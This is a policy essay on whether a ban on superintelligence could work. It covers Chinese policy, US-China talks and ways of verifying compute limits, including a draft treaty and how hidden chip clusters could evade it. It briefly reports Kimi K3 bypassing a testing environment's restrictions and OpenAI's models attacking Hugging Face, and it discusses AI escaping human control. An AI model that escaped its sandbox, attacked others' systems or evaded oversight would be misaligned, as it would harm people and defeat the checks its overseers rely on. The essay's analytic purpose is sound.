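China's government takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, which accepted that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version warned of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the September 2026 version warned of a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control.

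In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months earlier, regulators had issued guidelines telling developers to better detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy.

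Chinese officials also reject the slowdown that Americans have proposed. In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI while continuing to limit China's access to chips. In response, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These reactions were predictable because the plan would preserve America's lead, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally.

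Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. These export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also make China less willing to slow down with it.

Chinese companies say little about stopping development. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with the US in self-improving AI. In September, 35 Chinese researchers outlined five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

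Chinese developers acknowledge some dangers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that AI agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing environment's restrictions. But Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, came to the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that worried Americans, and said its makers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks".

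jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, they are playing the low-risk game, in which the best response to American restraint is to build, and this weakens the case for a unilateral ban. Mint similarly reported that, in the near future, the people who build and regulate China's leading models would not slow down while America refined its own.

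All this evidence comes from a period when China was behind and American companies were racing ahead, so it doesn't show how Beijing would behave if the United States stopped. A commentary from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation compares the belief that China wants superintelligence to the domino theory, the mistaken idea about communism that helped take America into the Vietnam War. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but American legislators would be taking a large risk if they assumed that China doesn't want superintelligence. The first premise is therefore plausible for a unilateral ban but unproven for a reciprocal one.

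### From an incident channel to "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi have moved a little closer to an agreement. They met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The term is misleading because Trump's administration uses it for AI in general, so talks about "super intelligence" are not necessarily about systems that outperform all humans.

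In Shenzhen, the two leaders' positions were still far apart. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes Trump as telling other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he would not allow anything to "stifle" it.

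The next day, 20 November, he said he and Xi had agreed to create "some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the only concrete example, that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

Neither the incident channel nor the military rule would limit what companies may develop. A military commander could keep a person in charge of every launch while laboratories in both countries trained superintelligence. The channel would at least let each government ask the other about a dangerous system, which would help with any later agreement.

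Trump may also find it hard to deliver more. Analysts told CNA that the Democrats' victory in the midterms had left him less able to keep promises, and that China was ready to retaliate against further chip restrictions. He and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

### Who gains from talk of a race?

Some critics think American companies created much of the fear behind this objection. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon used the threat to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that rules on technologies such as facial recognition could make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

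Others used the threat of China to sell their products. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, called it an open secret that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

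80,000 Hours found that some of the people most vocal about the AI race with China had also pushed to sell it more chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned that China was "nanoseconds behind" and argued that selling it Nvidia chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks said that every month of America's lead counted, but as White House AI czar he worked to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

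This is good evidence about motives, since anyone who believed that a few months could decide the future of the world would be unlikely to sell the other side the means to catch up. But it doesn't refute the China objection, because Epoch and AISI, which don't sell chips, estimate that Chinese models are only months behind. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race story have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), contributed to that story by funding research centres that shaped US policy on China.

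Critics of the argument that America would lose the AI race to China have a better case when they point out that people use it against measures much milder than a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they would help or harm America's position. That may be right about testing and reporting requirements, but it doesn't answer the objection to a ban on superintelligence, which is meant to stop the leading companies from going any further.

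### Can anybody win?

Supporters of a ban often reply that, in the words of a 2026 Bangor Daily News headline, "Nobody wins the race to superintelligence." They argue that if people can't control the system, it makes no difference whether Americans or Chinese switch it on, so the lead that ITIF wants to protect is worthless.

The claim that nobody can win the race holds if loss of control is nearly certain. At lower risks, somebody might well win. In the low-risk game, a single builder has a 95% chance of success, and the other country has good reason to fear that success. So people who say that nobody can win have to defend a high estimate of the danger, and much of their disagreement with the hawks is about that estimate. Hawks can also accept that the danger is high and argue that if China is going to build anyway, careful American developers should get there first. That argument depends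 on how much safer those developers would be.

Hawks have a similar burden of proof, because beating China is worth the danger only if the chance of losing control is low. Neither Trump's remarks nor ITIF's statement includes an estimate of that chance. A critic who puts it at 20% and accepts the payoffs in the game should favour a reciprocal ban.

Amodei tries to avoid choosing between slowing down and staying ahead of China. He would slow AI development only as far as America's lead allows. Qian quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, "unpaced" Chinese projects will overtake them. On her trip to Washington, she asked people how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that many would always want a larger one, in which case the right moment to slow down would never come.

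Epoch's average suggests that America could pause for about seven months before losing its lead, but a conditional ban has no fixed length and could last for decades. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a ban that lapses after six months unless China adopts a matching one. America would then risk most of its lead but probably not all of it, and both governments would have a deadline for negotiations. But six months is very little time to agree on a treaty, given that the two countries took two months to get from an incident channel to a promise of unspecified guardrails.

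## Could anyone check that a ban was being kept?

A treaty that bound both countries would also need verification, and critics doubt that compliance could be verified for AI. A nuclear programme needs reactors, enrichment plants and test sites, whereas a superintelligence would be a set of files in a building that looked much like one running a chatbot. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at factory gates could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. That kind of check wouldn't work for a trained AI model, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The critics argue that if nobody can detect cheating, a ban would restrain only those who choose to obey it.

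The objection is strongest against an international agreement, because a government enforcing its own law can search offices and question employees under oath. It applies less to the 2025 statement, which contains no rule that anyone could check.

Supporters reply that inspectors can look for the hardware needed to build a superintelligence, so they don't need to recognise the system itself. With present methods, building one would probably take thousands of specialised chips running for months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is based on this idea. A shorter version (Scher and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, presents the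 treaty as an example of how the prohibition in the 2025 statement could work in practice.

### Finding the chips

AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies supply most of the fast memory. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record every new chip and track it to a declared data centre. They would miss chips sold before inspections began or made in a secret factory. Manufacturers already keep sales records and the United States restricts exports, but no treaty requires anyone to register chips.

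Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The draft treaty measures computing capacity in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that draws about 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts, and governments already have satellites that can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat. A state could hide chips in a factory that also uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters. But sixteen H100s draw only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites would not detect anything unusual.

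The table shows how quickly hidden clusters of different sizes could carry out 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows for training a model. It assumes the chips run at half their top speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellites | Draft's target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | High | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | High | Day 1 |
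| 1,000 | 12 days | Moderate | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | None | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | None | Year 2 |

To find the smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, black-market investigations and informers.

### Inside a known data centre

Chips that train models can also run them, so inspectors have to find out what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. The simplest way to start is to visit the data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments gave them access. Most of the other methods they studied needed years of research first.

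Companies and armies would worry that inspectors might learn their secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could open only a few randomly chosen racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. If an operator has tampered with 20 of 1,000 racks, inspectors who open 100 at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. But sampling can't reveal a building that inspectors don't know about, and a state can refuse to let inspectors in, as the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War.

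An operator could also declare every job that its chips run. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, then check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the available computing time. That check would have little margin for error. On the draft's assumptions, a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations would take a single H100 about 280,000 hours. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million hours in a month, so an operator could complete the run by hiding 4% of that time. With 100,000 chips, hiding 0.4% would be enough. The trusted computers don't exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call them "a tall order".

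It may be more practical to limit the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, but chips running a chatbot only have to send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections outside it. Such a group could answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though new training methods that exchange less data would make it less effective.

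Monitoring could also be built into the chip. A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying to messages from servers in known places, because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives within a hundredth of a second of the server sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device reply in its place.

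Chips could also keep a log of what they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, reports that some of the security features this requires are already common because they protect against hackers. Protecting the log from the chip's owner is harder, particularly if the owner is a government with skilled engineers and unlimited access to the chip. Alternatively, separate devices could be attached to intercept data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. Both sides could examine these devices beforehand, and engineers could fit some of them to existing chips.

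None of this hardware is ready for monitoring compliance with a treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years. The draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate that monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop if it had to withstand a state secretly trying to cheat. By November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both kinds of monitoring until researchers make substantial progress.

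### Informers, interviews and spies

A secret project also needs people, and Baker and colleagues describe three methods that rely on them: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Governments have long used all three and could apply them here with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a secret AI project.

A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if many people are involved. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one of them does is 87% with 200 people and under 10% with ten. A state can reduce the risk by choosing loyal staff and threatening the rest, so the draft treaty offers asylum to informers and their families. Interviewers may notice when people's accounts conflict, but a small group can keep its accounts consistent more easily.

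### The draft treaty's rules

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included a draft treaty of this kind before Scher and colleagues wrote their much more detailed one. Their treaty defines superintelligence differently from the 2025 statement, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance, so they limit training compute instead.

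| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ on further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

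DeepSeek-V3, one of the many existing models above the top limit, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and each would have a veto. A technical body would track chips, monitor how people use them and propose changes to the limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Each country would then update its register at least every 90 days.

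If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule allows the treaty to start before the monitoring technology is ready, because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than working out what it is computing. However, harmless services might have to close.

A country that suspected another of cheating could request a "challenge inspection", with access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes them harder to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft treaty would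 let a country treat its rival's veto as a sign of guilt, but the country would be acting on suspicion rather than proof.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or help people train models outside monitored sites. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned research.

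A country accused of breaking the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb data centres, even in countries that had never joined, which raises the separate question of whether anyone should hold such power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that members could also hold back non-members by controlling chips, factories and cloud computing. To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

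The limits leave at least one gap. A cluster of 16 H100s needs no monitoring. It would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 73 days to reach 10²³, the limit on further training of older models. A small team could therefore train a powerful open-weight model past that limit within a few months on unmonitored chips.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they accept that the political will doesn't exist. They also concede that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

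### A limit that has to keep falling

A compute limit gets weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the computing required falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵/3³, or about 4 × 10²³, in three years. If it falls to a sixth each year, the model will take 10²⁵/6³, or about 5 × 10²². Either way, a limit fixed at 10²⁴ would forbid the model today but allow it in three years.

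Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study, probably the same one. The two figures therefore shouldn't be treated as independent estimates.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, or 2.3-fold a year, while the 2024 study implied 22,000-fold. It also finds that gains were smaller for smaller models. For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold. If this pattern holds for larger models, cheats limited to a few chips would benefit less from new methods than the big laboratories have.

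The highest figures come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares individual models that reached the same level of capability with different amounts of computing. The reductions in computing ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

The last column of the table shows how often the authorities would have to halve a limit to keep forbidding the same model.

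| Estimate | Gain per year | Operations needed in three years for what takes 10²⁵ today | Time between halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tiny models | 1.35 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 28 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, total | 2.3 times | 9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
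| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 times | 5 × 10²² | 5 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 10²² | 4 months |

The draft lets the head of the technical body tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, which is faster than treaty bodies usually act. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

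The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two and a half years one H100 could do the work that takes 16 today. If it grew sixfold every year, that would take about a year and a half. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

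Progress also comes in jumps. The 2024 study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The authorities might not learn of another such invention until it had already made a computing limit obsolete.

This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. The estimates in the table come from years when companies were spending heavily to find savings, so a research ban that worked would slow the decline. But if people evaded it, the authorities would have to guess how far to lower the limit, because they wouldn't know what secret projects had discovered.

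### Small sites, old chips and models at work

A state could avoid building a large data centre by spreading a training run over many small ones. In principle, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about a week, or a month if slow connections wasted three-quarters of their capacity. The draft treats linked sites as a single cluster, which makes such a run illegal but doesn't help anyone find it. Scher and Thiergart expected cheats to spread their training in this way, so they recommended tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings.

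Tracking is least reliable for chips already in circulation. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If China hid 1,000 of them, it could complete a banned training run in 12 days. A register would expose the hidden chips only if sellers' records led to them or someone reported them.

Checking what AI does after training may be harder still. Existing models can do AI research without breaking any limit on training, and they can give better answers when they use more computing power. Slow connections between groups of chips wouldn't prevent this, because models could still run.

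Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that this would be much harder to monitor than training, but thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for it to matter much. That assumption looks weaker since METR estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of Anthropic's research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI research done by AI and found that it kept accelerating without more chips or more human researchers in 49% of simulations. The result depended more on how quickly AI becomes more efficient than on all other inputs combined. The model ignores possible shortages of computing for training and experiments, so the true chance may be lower.

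Research that needs little hardware leaves the fewest traces. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft's commentary acknowledges that a project to develop a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

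MIRI explained its choice of limits in a separate post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A commenter on the post thought 10²⁰ operations might be enough to build superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many in a little over a day. The commenter concluded that a limit so low would be impractical to enforce, and that any plan should avoid depending on one. If 10²⁰ operations are enough, the critics are right that compute limits can't prevent superintelligence.

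### How often would inspectors have to succeed?

Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the low-risk game between the United States and China, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery passed about 36%. Two independent methods, each with a 20% chance of catching a violation in time, would just reach that level, since the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

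Baker and colleagues make a similar case for combining methods. They describe six "largely independent" layers: monitoring built into chips, two kinds of add-on device, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If the layers failed independently and each had an even chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice they would often fail together. A government hiding a site, for example, would keep inspectors' devices out and intimidate the staff. The paper also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little reassurance about small ones.

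Inspectors also have to find a violation in time, and a low limit helps them do so. Ten thousand hidden H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, before a challenge inspection had properly begun. But the largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much computing. With 2025 methods, the same chips would need 19 months to match them, drawing 7 megawatts throughout. If superintelligence takes at least that much computing, spies, satellites and worried employees would have more than a year to expose the project. If better methods cut the requirement to a hundredth, the time to expose it would fall to less than a week.

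## Does a ban that cannot be checked help or backfire?

A ban cannot be reliably verified if inspectors would miss most secret projects until it was too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own. If this is right, such a ban would achieve nothing. Other critics think it could make matters worse by stopping the wrong people or hiding the danger.

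Both complaints apply to an international agreement and to a national law that its government can't enforce, but not to the 2025 statement, which nobody can secretly break.

### If only the careful stop

Mindplex warns that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it", and names North Korea, Iran, criminals and terrorists. The worry is reasonable because the developers most likely to obey a ban may also be the most careful.

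Suppose a careful developer's superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 30% chance. Without a ban, a careful developer has a 75% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%, or 15%. If a ban stops all the careful developers and none of the careless ones, the risk while it lasts is 30% multiplied by the chance that a careless project succeeds. The ban increases the risk only if that chance is above 50%. If a careless developer's superintelligence has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe instead, that threshold falls to 37.5%.

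Mindplex's criminals are unlikely to have anything like a 50% chance, given how many chips they would need. China is a more serious candidate, since its companies are only months behind. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up with today's best models. They admit that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

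### Hidden work and false confidence

A ban could also move AI development from companies to militaries. Bostrom worries that an exemption for national security could lead to more destructive uses of AI, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Lawmakers can leave out the exemption, but a government that wants superintelligence badly enough may break the ban anyway.

Secret government projects would make an uncheckable ban worse than no ban only if they were more dangerous than the companies they replaced. AI companies have had serious accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But the public found out about that attack, and outside researchers investigated it. A secret military laboratory would be unlikely to let outside researchers such as METR investigate an accident.

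A ban that cannot be checked could also create false confidence. Governments that think it is working might spend less on spying or on research into controlling AI. Intelligence agencies seldom trust rivals enough to assume they are obeying a ban they signed, though the legislators who fund those agencies might. Bostrom also fears "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risks. But he accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring safety research more money, because politicians could support that research as a milder alternative.

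### Chips and methods in waiting

A ban on large training runs might not stop engineers from designing better chips or researchers from finding better methods. Leading laboratories could then quickly make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it, a situation that AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls an overhang. When the ban ended or broke down, progress might jump, and people would have less time to study each new system before the next arrived.

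Suppose that each year before a five-year ban, developers quadrupled their training compute and better methods tripled what they could do with it, multiplying effective compute by 12. The table shows how large a jump in effective compute would be possible when the ban ended, under three assumptions about what continued during it.

| During the ban | Chips improve each year | Methods improve each year | Jump available after five years | Same progress at the old pace |
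|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs stop | 1.4 times | 3 times | 1,300 times | 2.9 years |
| Chip demand and research also fall | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 19 times | 14 months |
| Chip demand falls and research stops | 1.2 times | None | 2.5 times | 4 months |

Even in the first case, superintelligence would arrive about two years later than without the ban. The danger is that nearly three years of progress might happen in the few months it takes to train a model. The jump would be larger if companies had kept building data centres for chatbots and could switch them all to training.

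Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for such jumps in several hundred graphs of other technologies and found no good example (*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, 2023). The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars and broke the record repeatedly for two years, but the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

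Heninger gives several reasons to expect a smaller jump in AI. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and the workers are slow to return. AI companies also buy so many chips that chip development would probably slow without them.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog made the good point that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend on computing power that keeps getting cheaper. Another commenter, under Heninger's post, pointed to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships while engineers went on improving aircraft. The US Navy then built carriers very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger found the data on warships too unreliable to settle the matter, and the war explains the carriers better than the treaty does.

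A commenter on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that nobody proposes removing every limit at once. That is a fair answer if the ban ends by agreement, but a weak ban may well end when one side catches the other cheating, and both would then race with whatever they had. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could break out of their treaty quickly if the chips were left in place. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

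### What an unchecked ban could still do

A ban can deter companies even if they are unlikely to be caught breaking it. Suppose a chip supplier would earn $10 million from an illegal order but lose a lawful business worth $10 billion if anyone found out. The supplier should refuse the order if the chance of discovery is above 0.1%. Banks, insurers and cloud companies would face similar choices. This deterrent works much better against private projects than against state ones, because a government that controls its suppliers can order them to help.

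Stigma would make recruitment harder as well. Heninger's reasons for doubting an overhang are also reasons to think even a weakly enforced ban would slow progress, because ambitious students and investors would go elsewhere.

A ban would also give whistleblowers a violation to report. At present, an employee who reveals that a company is trying to build superintelligence exposes a lawful business plan and may have broken a confidentiality agreement. If the work were a crime, the law could protect the employee. Similarly, a government that discovered a foreign project could accuse its rival of breaking a promise, which would make it easier to persuade allies to impose sanctions.

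Finally, a weak ban might allow time to develop better verification. A short ban would give cheats less time and leave a smaller overhang than a long one. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that the biggest data centres were idle. Inspectors could confirm this with existing technology.

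### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an example of a weapons ban without checks on compliance. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and it took effect in 1975. It had 188 member states by February 2025, according to *Risky Business*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system because neither superpower trusted the other. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would be spies, while the United States feared that a hidden Soviet programme would evade them.

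President Nixon had already renounced US biological weapons in November 1969, partly because of a CIA assessment that the Soviet military was sceptical about their use. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, calls the assessment "far off the mark". She has visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviewed more than 100 of the scientists.

Soviet leaders secretly ordered a modern biological weapons programme in 1971, a year before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 they created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. The whole programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Most new scientists thought they were doing ordinary research. Those who advanced were told that the work was for defence against an American programme, and they learned that it was for attack only at the next level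 of clearance. The KGB watched them constantly, and objectors had no free press or independent legislator to turn to.

In April 1979, workers at a military site in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a ventilation filter, and about 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped. Dozens of people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980, American military intelligence had accounts from four Soviet sources that pointed to the military site, but Soviet officials kept blaming the meat and the United States could not send inspectors. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar expansion of the biological weapons program. No senior member of the program defected until 1989.

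Biopreparat's 16 years without a senior defector weaken the case for relying on informers to expose a secret AI project. If 1,000 insiders knew enough to expose the program, it had at least a 50% chance of lasting that long only if each insider's chance of defecting was about 1 in 23,000 per year or lower. Few AI projects outside a police state could count on defections being that rare.

The treaty's legal remedies achieved little. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, to pursue a debunked claim about laboratories in Ukraine. Governments also failed to agree on inspections, and negotiations on a verification system ended in 2001, according to *Back to Future Verification Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022), from the UN's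 disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

### What each side takes from it

Critics can say that the United States kept its promise under the Biological Weapons Convention while the Soviet Union built a vast arsenal. The treaty may even have made cheating more attractive. The director of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, told an interviewer that Moscow saw these weapons as a cheap way to surprise the Americans, and the surprise was greater because the Americans had stopped making them.

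The secrecy also made the work more dangerous. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat anthrax patients while officials hid the cause. People running a hidden AI project would likewise struggle to ask outsiders for help after an accident.

Supporters reply that few other countries followed the Soviet example. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, counts around two dozen countries believed to have had biological weapons programmes at some point in the past century, and says most of these programmes were small, brief and unsophisticated. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* reports that the number of suspected programmes has been falling since the 1960s.

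It is unclear how much credit the treaty deserves. NTI says the treaty "has driven the dismantling of more than 20 offensive bioweapons programs". That is nearly every programme Carus counted, and some of those, including America's, ended before the treaty existed. The number of active programmes may have reached eight as late as 1990, which would also conflict with the claim of a steady decline since the 1960s.

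The low count could also partly reflect poor information. Carus notes that many programmes came to light only after they had ended. Paxton and Yassif, writing for NTI, say that without monitoring it is very difficult to know which countries' biological research is legitimate. China, for example, denies ever having had an active weapons programme, but the United States has alleged an extensive one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

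Still, the United States did not restart its biological weapons programme when it suspected Soviet cheating. This counts against the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that each side would continue. But the United States could safely hold back because it had nuclear weapons and Nixon's government saw little military use for biological ones.

AI companies and their governments would give up far more than states did when they banned biological weapons. Anthrax bombs had no commercial market, but a more capable AI model earns money long before it becomes superintelligent. Stigma would have to overcome that incentive every year. One successful violation would also matter more. The secret Soviet bioweapons programme didn't let Moscow dominate the world, whereas one hidden superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage or escape everyone's control.

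Large AI projects are easier to see than biological weapons programmes. Smithson writes that biological weapons sites have few distinctive features outside and look much like ordinary laboratories inside, whereas satellites can spot a large data centre. She also describes how UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological programme after the 1991 Gulf War, although it employed only about 500 people and Iraq worked hard to hide it. But Iraq had just lost the war, and neither the United States nor China would accept inspections on the terms imposed on a defeated country.

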